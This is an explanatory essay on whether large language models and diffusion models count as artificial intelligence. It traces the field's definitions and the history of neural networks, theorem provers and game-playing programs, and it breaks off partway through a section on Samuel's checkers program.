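# Should large language models and image diffusion models count as artificial intelligence?

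## What is being classified, and four tests for calling something AI

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field, named in 1955, that tries to make machines do what people take to need intelligence. The name also covers the systems the field produces, which have had little in common technically. Some prove theorems by logic, some search through chess moves, and others apply rules that programmers wrote down after interviewing doctors. In everyday talk, "AI" now mostly means two newer kinds of program: large language models (LLMs), which write text, and image diffusion models, which make pictures. Some people object that these are not AI but only machine learning, statistics, or autocomplete on a very large scale. Whether they are right depends partly on what the programs do and partly on what "AI" means, which researchers have never agreed on.

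An LLM takes in text and puts out text. Software first cuts the input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each one into numbers. The model then computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. After "The capital of France is", a trained model gives "Paris" a high probability and "banana" a very low one. The software picks a token, usually one of the likelier ones, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again on the longer text. Writing a page takes hundreds of rounds. Developers first train the model to predict the next token in a vast collection of writing, then usually train it further to follow instructions and solve problems.

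A diffusion model turns a grid of random noise into an image, usually guided by a written description of the picture the user wants. Developers train it on pictures with added noise, so that it learns to estimate which part of a noisy picture is noise. To make a new picture, the software subtracts some of the estimated noise from the random grid and feeds the result back in, often for dozens of rounds. The starting grid has no picture hidden in it, but each round moves it a little closer to something that resembles the training pictures and fits the description.

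### The older methods

Classifying both kinds of program means comparing them with methods already called AI. One large family of these methods is symbolic, meaning that the program works on explicit symbols, rules or search steps that people wrote. Aalto University's *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, a page from an online course, gives an example with five rules for playing noughts and crosses, which include starting in a corner, completing a line when possible and blocking an opponent who is about to complete one. A program that follows these rules never loses, but it doesn't learn anything, and a reader can see from the rules why it makes each move.

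A statistical method instead uses probabilities or other quantities estimated from data. For example, suppose a simple spam filter is built from data in which "prize" appears in 5% of junk messages and 0.1% of wanted ones, making it fifty times as common in junk, while "meeting" is ten times as common in wanted mail. If half of all mail is junk, the odds start even. A message containing both words then has odds of 1 × 50 × 1/10, or five to one in favour of junk, a probability of about 83%. The calculation treats the two words as independent, which they seldom are, but it doesn't require anyone to write a rule for either word.

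A program uses machine learning when it improves by fitting its numbers to data or experience. The spam filter qualifies if it revises its word counts each time a user marks a message as junk. So does a program that predicts house prices from floor area by fitting a straight line to past sales. A neural network is a more elaborate case, made of layers of simple units. In a network that reads handwritten digits, the first layer takes in the brightness of each dot in the image. Each unit in the later layers adds up the signals it receives, weighted by the strengths of its connections, and passes on a result. The last layer has ten units, one per digit, and training adjusts the connection strengths until the right unit usually responds most strongly.

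These families overlap. A neural network is a form of machine learning and, in the broad sense used here, a statistical method too. LLMs and diffusion models are neural networks, so they belong to all three families. Their core is not symbolic, because people write the training procedure but not the rules that determine each word or patch of colour the finished model produces.

### Where the name came from

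Language Log's *The history of "artificial intelligence"* points out that the phrase has older uses in unrelated contexts, some of them hundreds of years old. The field's use of it begins with *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955), a funding proposal dated 31 August 1955 for ten people to spend two months of the following summer on the subject at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire. John McCarthy taught mathematics there, and Marvin Minsky held a fellowship at Harvard. Their co-proposers were Nathaniel Rochester, who had helped design IBM's 701 computer, and Claude Shannon, who had developed the mathematical theory of information at Bell Telephone Laboratories.

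The proposers based the project on the conjecture that learning and every "other feature of intelligence" can in principle be described so exactly that a machine could simulate it. They then listed seven topics: automatic computers, programming a computer to use a language, "neuron nets", the theory of the size of a calculation, self-improvement, abstractions, and randomness and creativity. Under neuron nets, they asked how to arrange a set of hypothetical neurons to form concepts, and they listed Minsky and Rochester among those already working on the problem. Under abstractions, they hoped to describe how machines might form them "from sensory and other data". Under randomness and creativity, they guessed that creative thinking differs from merely competent thinking by the injection of some randomness, guided by intuition.

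LLMs partly match this list, since they are neural networks that use language. But McCarthy and colleagues speculated that much of human thought consists of manipulating words by "rules of reasoning and rules of conjecture", which is very different from estimating the next token. The proposal shows that the founders named a set of aims before they had a method. Neural networks and rules were both candidate methods from the start.

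The new name also narrowed the older idea of a thinking machine. In his popular 1949 book *Giant Brains*, Edmund Berkeley had argued that every digital computer was one, because switches and neurons do the same sort of thing. The historian Thomas Haigh, in the Communications of the ACM column *Conjoined Twins* (2023), describes AI as a retreat from that position. Arithmetic and payroll no longer counted as thought under the new name, which covered only certain activities that were hard to program, such as learning, forming concepts or handling language.

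McCarthy gave two reasons for choosing the words. He and Shannon had just been collecting papers for a volume on automata, and Shannon wanted a modest title that did not suggest machine intelligence. Many of the papers they received seemed pedestrian to McCarthy. So for the summer project, he recalled in *The Dartmouth Conference* (1987), he "wanted to nail the flag to the mast". He gave the other reason in his review of *The Question of Artificial Intelligence*, a collection of essays on the field. He wanted to escape association with cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in animals and machines, because he thought its concentration on analog feedback was misguided. He also wanted to avoid having to accept its leading figure, Norbert Wiener, "as a guru or having to argue with him". The name took time to become standard. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who came to Dartmouth with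 one of the few working programs, kept using "complex information processing" for some years.

The linguist Emily Bender draws a harsher conclusion from this history. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), she argues that the phrase was a marketing term even in its first use, when it tied diverse problems together for a funder, and that it has never referred to a coherent set of technologies. The historical record supports her second claim. Haigh's *AI History Project* also finds very little technical continuity in what has been called AI since the 1950s. But a field can be unified by its aims. Medicine includes vaccines, surgery and talking therapy, which share a purpose but hardly any technique. Bender accepts that AI names a research field, with its own conferences and journals, in which people have tried both symbolic and statistical approaches. It therefore makes sense to ask whether a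 system belongs to AI, even if a buyer would learn little from the answer about the technology in a given product.

### "Only machine learning"

Teachers usually draw these terms as nested circles. AI is the outermost circle and contains machine learning, which contains neural networks, which include both LLMs and diffusion models. Symbolic programs such as the noughts-and-crosses player fall within AI but outside machine learning. The textbook chapter *What is deep learning*, from Deep Learning with Python, describes AI as "the effort to automate intellectual tasks normally performed by humans", and counts both machine learning and many approaches that involve no learning as AI. Deep learning is machine learning with many-layered neural networks, and Penn State places generative AI, including LLMs, inside it.

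On this view, machine learning is a kind of AI, so the fact that a system is machine learning is no reason to deny that it is AI, just as the fact that something is a dog is no reason to deny that it is an animal.

Not everyone places machine learning entirely inside AI. In *Introduction to Machine Learning and Deep Learning* (2020), Sebastian Raschka draws the two as overlapping circles, because people can use machine learning to develop AI but not every application of machine learning counts as AI. His view is reasonable. Astronomers were fitting curves to observations by least squares in the early nineteenth century, and it would be odd to say that they were doing AI. The house-price program does much the same thing with a straight line. But if some machine learning is AI and some is not, calling LLMs "only machine learning" is not enough to exclude them. Someone who makes that objection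 also has to say what LLMs lack. Raschka's own criterion is a human-like form of intelligence.

### Four tests

Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, whose *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* is the field's standard textbook, sort definitions of AI by two choices. A definition may concern how a system thinks or how it acts, and it may measure the system against human beings or against an ideal of rationality. That yields four kinds:

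- *Acting humanly.* Alan Turing's test of 1950 is the model. A machine passes if a person who exchanges written messages with it cannot tell it from a human being.
- *Thinking humanly.* Newell and Simon compared the steps of their General Problem Solver with the steps people took on the same puzzles. A correct answer was not enough for them.
- *Thinking rationally.* This is the tradition of logic, in which a program draws valid conclusions from what it knows.
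- *Acting rationally.* The system takes the action with the best expected outcome, by whatever means.

Russell and Norvig prefer the last. In their 2003 edition, quoted in Rapaport's *Some Definitions of "Artificial Intelligence"*, they describe AI as the study of agents, which are systems that "receive percepts from the environment and perform actions".

The two rows of this scheme, acting and thinking, correspond to two tests that people apply when they argue over whether a particular system is AI, called here task and mechanism. Two more tests, descent and usage, fall outside the scheme because they concern how the label has spread rather than what the system does. These names are not standard terms, but each test has respectable backing.

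Under **the task test**, a system is AI if it does something that needs intelligence when people do it. The best-known version is Minsky's definition of AI as making machines do things that would "require intelligence if done by men". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artificial Intelligence* treats this as a standard formulation, alongside a similar one from McCarthy. The test has the advantage that we can apply it by observing what the system does. It also doesn't imply that the machine is intelligent, only that a person would need intelligence to do the same job.

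The task test admits too much. Long division requires intelligence when a person does it, so a pocket calculator passes. In practice, researchers have added an unstated condition that ordinary programming cannot yet do the task. Rapaport records a 1971 remark, which Donald Michie credited to Bertram Raphael, that AI is a collective name for problems "we do not yet know how to solve properly by computer". Rapaport notes that, by this definition, a problem drops out of AI once it is solved. The tendency to stop calling a method AI once machines do the task well is known as the AI effect, and it means that every successful system eventually fails the test. Minsky's wording does not include the added condition, so anyone who relies on that condition to exclude a working system has changed the definition.

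**The mechanism test** requires a system to do the task in the right way, but it is hard to say which way is right. Pei Wang's 2019 definition, also in Rapaport's list, makes intelligence the capacity to adapt "while operating with insufficient knowledge and resources", so a fixed program fails however well it performs. Other people require reasoning, a model of the world, or understanding. McCarthy (2007) took a middle position. In *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, he wrote that AI need not limit itself to methods found in living things, but he complained that chess programs were "substituting large amounts of computation for understanding". He did not conclude that they were not AI, but he thought they were poor science and compared them to fruit flies that geneticists had bred for racing.

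**The descent test** classifies a system by who built it, from which ideas, and in which institutions. The history of A*, an algorithm for finding the shortest route across a map, makes this test hard to ignore. Researchers at the Stanford Research Institute published A* in 1968 while programming a robot, Shakey, to find its way about. A* ranks each point by g + h, where g is the length of the route so far and h is an estimate of the distance still to go. An earlier algorithm by the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra ranks points by g alone, so if h is zero everywhere, A* becomes Dijkstra's algorithm. Yet A* entered the history of AI and Dijkstra's algorithm did not. Haigh's *Communications of the ACM* column attributes such differences largely to branding, institutional affiliation and accident. A defender of the mechanism test might answer that h is the intelligent part because it is an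 educated guess about where to look. That may be so, but it would be surprising if one added term determined whether an algorithm belonged to AI.

Haigh's lecture *Artificial Intelligence*, on AI as a brand, generalises the point by arguing that whether work was called AI depended more on people, institutions and funding than on technical content. This is good history, as Haigh intends it to be, but it works less well as a criterion because anything built by a laboratory with the right institutional background could count as AI.

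**The usage test** is the plainest. A system is AI if competent speakers, or the law, call it that. The programmer Simon Willison argued for something like this test in a blog post, *It's OK to call it Artificial Intelligence* (2024). He conceded that LLMs are not intelligent in the way people are, but held that readers already understand "AI" and that correcting the word gets in the way of more useful conversations. Two days later he called the post clumsily written and published a replacement. The original post reports the best objection, from the programmer Glyph Lefkowitz, that marketers use the label because laypeople confuse it with science fiction. If he is right, marketing has partly shaped common usage. Usage still determines what the word refers to, but it doesn't show that those systems deserve the word's associations.

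### A thermostat and a spam filter

Neither of these devices is hard to understand, so any disagreement about them must come from the tests. A plain thermostat measures the temperature of a room, compares it with a setting and switches the heating on or off. It barely qualifies under the task test, since a person would need very little intelligence to do the same, though a strict reader of Minsky might say that even a little is enough. Its mechanism is a single comparison, with no learning or reasoning. It descends from control engineering, and feedback devices like it were central to the cybernetics that McCarthy was trying to get away from. Hardly anyone calls it AI, but it meets the letter of Russell and Norvig's short definition because it receives a percept and performs an action. Aalto University challenges its students to say why a thermostat shouldn't count as AI if a fixed list of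 rules for noughts and crosses does.

The four tests disagree more about the spam filter. It passes the task test because a person doing the same job would have to read the mail. It passes the mechanism test if the requirement is learning, since it learns from examples, but fails if the requirement is understanding, since it only multiplies word frequencies, without any understanding of what a prize is. Its descent is also mixed, because the arithmetic comes from probability theory and the practice of training programs on labelled examples comes from machine learning. On usage, Aalto University lists spam filtering among the things that once seemed to require intelligence and have since become a background feature.

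Two people can therefore agree on every fact about the filter and still disagree about whether it is AI. The same can happen with an LLM, where the stakes are higher and people can more easily mistake a disagreement about tests for one about facts.

### AI, intelligent, or AGI?

Many arguments about whether a system is AI are actually about whether it is intelligent. Being AI is a matter of belonging to a field or a class of artefacts, while intelligence is a property that a system can have to some degree. McCarthy defined intelligence as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world", and denied that whether a machine is intelligent is a yes-or-no question. He wrote that intelligence involves many mechanisms, and that researchers had worked out how to give computers some of them and not others. In his view, programs that perform impressively with the mechanisms already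 understood should count as "somewhat intelligent". A chess program would then be AI without qualification, but only partly intelligent.

Calling a system artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an even stronger claim, because it means the system has roughly the breadth of human ability. Aalto University contrasts AGI with narrow AI, which handles one task or a bounded set of tasks. It also separates breadth from reliability, since a system may attempt many things and do some of them badly. McCarthy called human-level performance the "ultimate effort" of the field, while noting that many researchers aimed much lower. Their programs were still AI. If only AGI counted as AI, nothing built in the field's first half-century would have qualified.

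Willison suggested that people who want to deflate the claims made for chatbots should say "not AGI" instead of "not AI". This is good vocabulary advice, and it does not depend on his further remark that ChatGPT was beyond debate not AGI. He was judging the models of January 2024, and newer models need a fresh judgement, but the result will not affect whether they count as AI.

Understanding and consciousness are a separate issue. The philosopher John Searle used "strong AI" for the claim that a suitably programmed computer would literally understand and have mental states. That claim is about minds, and a system could have very broad abilities even if the claim were false. So a critic who says that an LLM does not understand what it writes may be right, and the LLM may still be AI. The critic's point would show that the LLM is not AI only if AI had to understand, and Minsky's definition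 does not require understanding.

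## Neural networks: in the 1955 proposal, out of the 1970s textbooks, back in the 1990s

Neural networks, the method behind both LLMs and diffusion models, are a hard case for the descent test. The 1955 Dartmouth proposal listed "neuron nets" among its topics. By the late 1970s the most popular AI textbook did not mention them, and in 1995 the textbook that eventually replaced it gave them a chapter. Technical progress helps explain why neural networks returned, but not why a topic in the founding document was dropped.

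### The Mark I Perceptron

The best-known early neural network was a physical machine. Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory in Buffalo, presented the idea behind it in a psychology journal. His paper, *The Perceptron* (Rosenblatt, 1958), asked how a brain senses, stores and uses information. Chauvet (2018), in *The 30-Year Cycle In The AI Debate*, quotes a 1957 report in which Rosenblatt expected such devices eventually to form concepts, translate languages and solve problems "through inductive logic", goals that largely resemble those of the Dartmouth proposal.

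The US Office of Naval Research paid for the Mark I Perceptron. According to the *Mark I Perceptron Operators' Manual* (Hay, Lynch and Smith, 1960), the machine took its input from a camera with 400 light sensors in a 20-by-20 grid, each either on or off. Wires ran more or less at random from the sensors to 512 "association units". Each of these switched on when the sum of its inputs exceeded a threshold, and then sent its own voltage, between −11 and +11 volts, to a response unit. The response unit switched on if the sum of the voltages reaching it exceeded a second threshold. The machine had eight response units, so it could give eight yes-or-no answers about a picture.

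Training changed only the 512 voltages that served as the machine's adjustable weights. A small electric motor set each voltage by turning a component much like a volume knob, at no more than about a sixteenth of a turn per minute, and the positions of these knobs were the machine's only memory.

In the training procedure that Hay and colleagues recommend, the operator shows the machine a picture and reads the response lights. If a light is right, the operator leaves it alone. If it is wrong, the operator flips a switch, and current flows to the motors of the association units that are active at that moment, turning their weights in the direction that corrects the answer. In modern notation, the rule for each weight is:

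new weight = old weight + step × (wanted answer − given answer) × input

The inputs and answers are each 0 or 1. Suppose that three association units, with weights of 0.2, −0.5 and 0.4, feed a response unit whose threshold is 0. A picture that should leave the response unit off activates the first and third units. Their weights add up to 0.6, so the response unit wrongly turns on. The correct answer minus the given answer is −1. With a step of 0.5, the two active weights each fall by 0.5, to −0.3 and −0.1, and the inactive unit's weight doesn't change. The same picture now gives −0.4, so the response unit stays off. Correcting the answer for one picture can make the answer for another wrong, so training repeats the pictures many times, but the rule eventually finds weights that classify every picture correctly if such weights exist.

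The results were modest. Albert Murray, an engineer at the same laboratory, trained the machine to pick out the letter X from nine other letters. *Perceptron Applications in Photo Interpretation* (Murray, 1961) reports that it responded to every X, but also to 59% of the other letters, including every E and every O. It did better with silhouettes that the researchers had traced from aerial photographs. Nobody had written a rule describing what an aircraft looks like, but after training on an aircraft parked inside a protective embankment, the machine responded to that pattern in 11 of 12 trials and gave two false alarms in 36.

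### What a single layer cannot compute

Marvin Minsky had built a neural network as a student in 1951. In 1969 he and Seymour Papert, a mathematician who also worked at MIT, published *Perceptrons*, a book about the limits of machines with one layer of adjustable weights. The usual example of these limits is exclusive-or, a function whose output is on when exactly one of its two inputs is on.

The unit has two weights, a and b, and switches on when the weighted sum of its inputs exceeds a threshold, t. With both inputs off, the sum is 0 and the unit must stay off, so t cannot be negative. With only one input on, the unit must switch on, so a and b must each be greater than t. Then a + b is greater than 2t, and since t is not negative, it is also greater than t. But with both inputs on, the unit must stay off, which requires a + b to be no greater than t. No weights and threshold meet all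 of these conditions, so training cannot find any that work.

Adding one unit that switches on only when both inputs are on solves the problem. With its weight at −2, a and b at 1, and the threshold at 0.5, the sum is 0 when neither input is on, 1 when only one is on, and 0 when both are on, which gives the right answer in each case.

The Mark I already had such in-between units, called association units. They were wired at random, and could have computed exclusive-or for two of the machine's sensors if the wiring was right. Minsky and Papert's deeper results concerned whole pictures. They proved, for example, that a perceptron can tell whether the number of lit dots is odd only if at least one association unit takes input from every dot. Deciding whether a figure is in one piece raises a similar difficulty. Adding more adjustable layers overcomes many of these limits, but nobody at the time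 had a good way to train them.

Minsky and Papert suspected that larger networks would be just as unproductive, but they had no theorem to support this. Rosenblatt's colleague David Block attacked their conjecture in a 1970 review, which Olazaran (1991) discusses at length in *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*. Block complained that their book treated as final a structure that perceptron researchers regarded as "a temporary handhold". But he admitted that the mathematics for analysing larger perceptrons did not yet exist, so he could not prove that they would overcome the limits Minsky and Papert had proved for simpler ones.

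### Out of the textbooks

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon developed the rival programme, which held that thinking consists of manipulating symbols. In 1976 they proposed that a "physical symbol system" is necessary and sufficient for general intelligent action. Part of their evidence was "the absence of specific competing hypotheses". Olazaran points out that this was weak evidence, because neural networks, the main competitor, had recently lost their researchers and funding.

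Newell and Simon's hypothesis did not strictly rule out networks. In the lecture slides *The History of AI*, Haigh notes that they saw neurons, real or simulated, as one possible material for building a symbol system. On that view, a network might run a mind as silicon runs a program, but its connection strengths would explain nothing about thought. Someone who believed this had little reason to teach neural networks in an AI course.

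The textbooks reflected that view. In *How the AI Boom Went Bust* (Communications of the ACM), Haigh identifies seven AI textbooks from 1971 to 1977. Their eight authors all held degrees from MIT or Stanford, and three had written their doctorates under Minsky. Patrick Winston, the director of MIT's AI laboratory, wrote the most widely adopted one, published in 1977. He did not mention neural networks in it, although he specialised in machine learning and computer vision, the two subjects where a reader would most expect to find the perceptron.

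Elaine Rich's 1983 textbook, which became the main rival to Winston's, gave neural networks two sentences. Rich wrote that people had often tried to build learning programs from random networks, but that "none of them have met with any degree of success", so she would say no more about the approach. She dismissed networks because she thought they had failed, and did not claim that they fell outside the definition of AI. She overstated the failure, since Murray's work with aircraft silhouettes had at least some success. Much of the rest of the syllabus would not have met her standard. Haigh observes that textbooks of the period mostly described specialised systems, few of which anyone ever used outside chosen demonstrations.

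One of the seven early textbooks in Haigh's slides was a partial exception to this exclusion. Richard Duda and Peter Hart's 1973 book on pattern classification taught the perceptron's learning rule as a technique for sorting data, though the slides call the early textbooks entirely symbolic. Most students would have learned about AI from Winston's or Rich's textbook. The number of students had also grown, with American universities awarding 15,121 bachelor's degrees in computer science in 1980–81, up from 2,388 ten years earlier.

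### How much the 1969 book explains

In the popular story, Minsky and Papert ended research on neural networks. According to The Scientist's *Of Great God Cybernetics And His Fair-Haired Child*, their book caused most researchers to neglect neural networks and "hop on the AI bandwagon instead", which implies that neural networks were not AI. Papert made fun of this history in his essay *One AI or Many?*, reproduced by Daily Papert, by retelling it as a fairy tale about two daughters of cybernetics, one natural and the other artificial.

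The dates do not fit the story well. Rosenblatt (1962) was already describing a 1961 article by Minsky as the view of "the loyal opposition". Olazaran found that a group at the Stanford Research Institute gave up neural networks for symbolic robotics in 1966, when funding for its machine, Minos, ran out. Newell judged in 1983 that symbolic AI had essentially become a separate approach by 1965.

Money had a good deal to do with the exclusion of neural networks from AI. Marvin Denicoff, who had managed research grants at the Office of Naval Research, told Olazaran that his office could offer $40,000 or $50,000, while ARPA, the Pentagon research agency that backed symbolic AI, could offer hundreds of thousands or even millions. Dominique Cardon, Jean-Philippe Cointet and Antoine Mazières, who study the history of AI through its publications, reach a similar conclusion in *La revanche des neurones*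 (2018). They cite an estimate that a small circle at MIT, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford received 75% of the AI research money that ARPA and the Air Force gave out between 1964 and 1974. They describe the 1969 book as an excommunication by people who had already taken control of how the field was defined.

In *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy*, Olazaran (1996) argues that the "official" reading of *Perceptrons*, that it proved researchers had to abandon neural networks, was a product of symbolic AI's institutional success. His case is strong on timing but weaker on causes. He starts from a principle in the sociology of science that technical superiority cannot explain who wins a controversy, because the controversy settles what counts as superior. This rules out in advance that the funders simply judged the machines correctly, a possibility his own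 interviews leave open. Marshall Yovits, who had overseen Rosenblatt's funding, thought a large perceptron would have been pointless with 1960s electronics, and Denicoff said Rosenblatt offered no large practical benefit.

The witnesses also disagree about when Rosenblatt's funding ran out. Denicoff said Rosenblatt had failed to win larger grants "well before" the book. But Richard O'Brien, who headed Rosenblatt's division at Cornell University, said in 1971 that Rosenblatt had been receiving hundreds of thousands of dollars a year until the Mansfield Amendment, which restricted the Pentagon's 1970 research budget to work of direct military relevance. Either way, several groups had left the field before the book appeared, and it gave them a respectable reason not to come back. When he died in a boating accident in 1971, Rosenblatt was still working on a perceptron that would see, hear and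 speak.

### Two communities in the citation record

Cardon and colleagues also tried to measure the split by searching Web of Science, an index of academic publications, in February 2018 for two sets of papers. The "connectionist" set, named after the school that explains thought through networks of simple connected units, contained 106,278 publications that used terms such as "perceptron", "deep learning" or "convolutional neural network". The "symbolic" set contained 65,522 that used terms such as "expert system", "theorem prover", "minimax" or "Lisp". They then compared how many works each set cited from each period between 1935 and 2005, adjusting for the size of the whole index. Connectionist work leads in the early years, symbolic work dominates from the mid-1960s to the early 1990s, and connectionist work leads again from the mid-1990s.

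The English version, *Neurons spike back*, also describes a separate map, built from 27,656 publications that mention "artificial intelligence". The map shows the 100 authors these publications cite most and links those often cited together. An algorithm that looks for tightly linked groups found two. One centres on David Rumelhart, Yann LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton, three leading figures in the revival of neural networks. The other includes Minsky, Newell, Simon and John McCarthy.

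The map is good evidence that two literatures formed, with different founders and different standard references. But it groups people who are cited together, even if they disagree. John Searle and Hubert Dreyfus, two of symbolic AI's fiercest critics, are in the symbolic group because people cite them in the same arguments. The connectionist group includes statisticians such as Leo Breiman, who is best known for methods based on decision trees, so "machine learning group" would be a more accurate name.

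The timeline needs more caution. It starts more than twenty years before Rosenblatt coined the word "perceptron", so its early part can only reflect what later authors chose to cite. Thousands of recent deep learning papers trace their method to Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts's 1943 article on model neurons, and each one makes the 1940s look more connectionist. Neither list of search terms includes "pattern recognition" or "machine learning", though much of the relevant work went on under those names. Citation counts also can't show whether one group pushed the other out or the two just had different interests. All 100 authors on the map come from papers that mention AI, so the exclusion was never complete in print.

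### Where the work went

Neural network research continued under other names. Much of it took place in engineering schools, where people called it pattern recognition, according to Haigh's *Between the Booms* in Communications of the ACM. At the University of Manchester, for instance, the neural network specialists had trained in electrical engineering and physics. Psychologists in the new field of cognitive science also used neural networks to model human perception and memory.

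In *Irreducible worlds of inexhaustible meaning* (2023), the historian Aaron Mendon-Plasek disputes the idea that this work ever left AI, arguing that AI, cybernetics and pattern recognition were already distinct, though overlapping, communities by the mid-1950s. Pattern recognition researchers were using the term "machine learning" by 1953, two years before the 1955 proposal for a summer project on artificial intelligence.

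They also had their own central problem, which Oliver Selfridge, a leading figure, described in 1955 as picking out what is significant from a background of irrelevant detail. A round mark on a page may be the letter O or the number 0, depending on what surrounds it, and Selfridge wanted programs to learn such distinctions from experience without the programmer having to understand them first. Mendon-Plasek finds that researchers of this kind often valued a learning program for its originality, meaning its ability to make guesses that its makers had not foreseen. They seldom defended a program by its percentage of correct answers, because they knew that scores from different data were hard to compare. Lindquist (2026), in *Weird A.I.*, similarly argues that the designers of early neural networks deliberately made room for intuition and emotion, an approach very different from theorem proving.

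If Mendon-Plasek is right, it is misleading to say that AI expelled one of its own branches. Haigh's slides summarise a different account by Newell, in which AI and pattern recognition separated gradually between 1955 and 1965 over whether to study problem solving or recognition. The two accounts are compatible if the communities were loosely joined at first. Cardon and colleagues note that researchers from both sides still attended the same big conferences in the early 1960s, and Minsky had worked on both kinds of system. But Mendon-Plasek's evidence counts against the textbook diagram that shows machine learning as a circle inside AI, because machine learning had a name and a research community before AI did.

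### The return

Researchers still needed a way to train networks with several adjustable layers. A weight near the input affects the answer only through the units that come after it, often along many paths, so it isn't obvious how much that weight contributed to an error. Rumelhart, Hinton and Ronald Williams brought a solution to wide attention in *Nature* in 1986. The method, backpropagation, replaces the all-or-nothing threshold with a smooth curve, so that a small change in any weight produces a small change in the error. It then calculates each weight's effect on the error by working backwards from the output, multiplying the effects along each path and adding the results.

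For example, suppose a small increase in one weight raises the next unit's output by 0.2 times as much, and an increase in that output raises the final error by 0.5 times as much. Raising the weight by 0.01 then raises the error along this path by about 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.001, so training lowers the weight a little. A computer can do this calculation for every weight in the network in one backward pass. Networks trained this way can learn exclusive-or because they can form the extra unit the problem needs.

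The revival began mostly outside the leading AI departments. Rumelhart was a psychologist, and Hinton had trained in both psychology and AI. In 1988 the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky, quoted by Chauvet, wrote that connectionism had recently been "an obscure cult" and that meetings of the Cognitive Science Society were starting to resemble "connectionist pep rallies". Meanwhile, engineers at Bell Labs were training networks to read handwritten ZIP codes for the US Postal Service.

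AI departments were more open to neural networks by then, because the market for rule-based expert systems had collapsed and researchers were looking for other ideas. In 1994 Haigh, then a student, interviewed the AI group at Manchester for a magazine. Its professor, David Brée, said that AI had perhaps three "islands of success", of which neural networks were the most recent. Another member was so committed to logic that he wanted AI to stand for "automated inference". Rereading the interview decades later, Haigh was startled that an AI professor had regarded neural networks as a recent addition to AI.

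Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig included neural networks in the first edition of their textbook, published in 1995, but gave them only one of its 27 chapters. They defined AI by rational action, so a network could count as AI because of what it did, without anyone having to settle whether thought consists of symbols.

### Which ancestors count?

The history of neural networks shows that the descent test needs a rule about which ancestors count. Neural networks have belonged to AI since 1955 if we go by the founding document, but by the leading textbooks, they were outside it in 1977 and back inside by 1995. The ideas go back to McCulloch and Pitts in 1943, before AI had a name. The people came from both inside and outside AI. Minsky worked on networks before he criticized them, and Hinton had studied AI, but many of those who kept the method going were engineers and psychologists.

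Cardon and colleagues quote the machine learning researcher Michael Jordan's remark that Norbert Wiener's intellectual agenda now dominates under McCarthy's terminology. That is ironic, given how McCarthy felt about Wiener, but the remark leaves out the neuron nets on McCarthy's own list.

A critic who says that AI means reasoning with symbols, and therefore excludes LLMs, is using the boundary that Winston and Rich drew. That boundary lasted about twenty years and rested partly on a sound proof about single-layer machines and partly on a mistaken guess about larger ones. The field's history alone cannot show that the 1977 textbook's boundary is better than the 1955 proposal's, so the critic also needs an argument about tasks or mechanisms.

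## Theorem provers, chess programs and expert systems

When AI textbooks left out neural networks, they covered programs that proved theorems, played board games or applied experts' rules instead. Few researchers disputed that these programs were AI. Yet in the 1990s IBM said its chess computer did not use AI, and companies that had bought "expert systems" in the 1980s ran much the same kind of software under another name.

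### Proving theorems by search

Newell and Simon brought a working program to Dartmouth in 1956, the Logic Theorist, which they had written with the programmer Cliff Shaw. It proved theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell set out to derive mathematics from logic. The program started with a few axioms and a few rules for deriving one formula from another.

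One of its proofs takes only two steps. The theorem is that if p implies not-p, then p is false:

(p → not-p) → not-p

The program had the axiom (A or A) → A. Substituting not-p for A gives (not-p or not-p) → not-p. Whitehead and Russell define "p → q" as "not-p or q", so "not-p or not-p" can be written as "p → not-p". This gives the theorem (p → not-p) → not-p.

For harder theorems, the program worked backwards. To prove a formula C, it looked for an axiom or an earlier theorem of the form "B implies C", and then tried to prove B, which might require proving another formula. Each stage usually had several candidates, so the attempts formed a branching tree in which most branches didn't lead to a proof. Trying every possible proof would have taken far too long, so the programmers supplied heuristics, or rules of thumb, for choosing branches. One was to try only formulas that resembled the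 target in structure.

The Logic Theorist proved 38 of 52 theorems in a few hours, according to Popular Science. In early 1956, Simon announced, "Over Christmas, Al Newell and I invented a thinking machine," according to Haigh's lecture on the AI brand. People have argued ever since about whether the Logic Theorist was the first AI program and whether its steps mirrored human thought.

### Looking ahead in a game

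A chess program can search a similar tree, except that an opponent chooses half the branches. Suppose the computer can play move A or move B, and the opponent has two replies to each. The program gives each of the four resulting positions a score, with higher numbers better for the computer:

- After A, the replies lead to +9 or −4.
- After B, they lead to +2 or +1.

The best score is +9, but the computer gets it only if the opponent cooperates. A sensible opponent would answer move A with the reply worth −4 and move B with the reply worth +1. Each move takes the value of that reply, so the program plays B. This method is called minimax because one side tries to minimise the score while the other tries to maximise it. A program that looks further ahead repeats this calculation at every level, working back from the last positions it examined.

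The scores come from an evaluation function, which the program uses instead of playing the game to the end. A crude one gives nine points for a queen, five for a rook, three for a bishop or knight and one for a pawn, then subtracts the opponent's total. Better ones add terms for factors such as king safety.

The program can also skip some positions. If it has calculated that B is worth +1 and then finds a reply to A worth −4, it doesn't need to examine the other replies to A, because A can't be worth more than −4. This shortcut, called alpha-beta pruning, never changes the value of the best move, and it lets the program look further ahead in the same time.

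Minimax came from outside AI. Korf (1997), in *Does Deep-Blue use AI?*, traces it to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's 1944 work on game theory, and credits AI research with adding the evaluation function and pruning in the 1950s.

### A checkers program that learned

Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, wrote a program that used minimax to play checkers (draughts). According to the University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy*, he first showed it in public on television on 24 February 1956, several months before the Dartmouth meeting. Thomas Watson, IBM's president, correctly predicted that showing the program to shareholders would raise the company's stock by fifteen points.

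Samuel wanted the program to work out how much each feature of a position mattered. *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959) describes how he gave it a list of 38 features, of which it used 16 at a time. The program multiplied each of the 16 by a weight that it had to find itself, then added the results to a separate score for being ahead in pieces.

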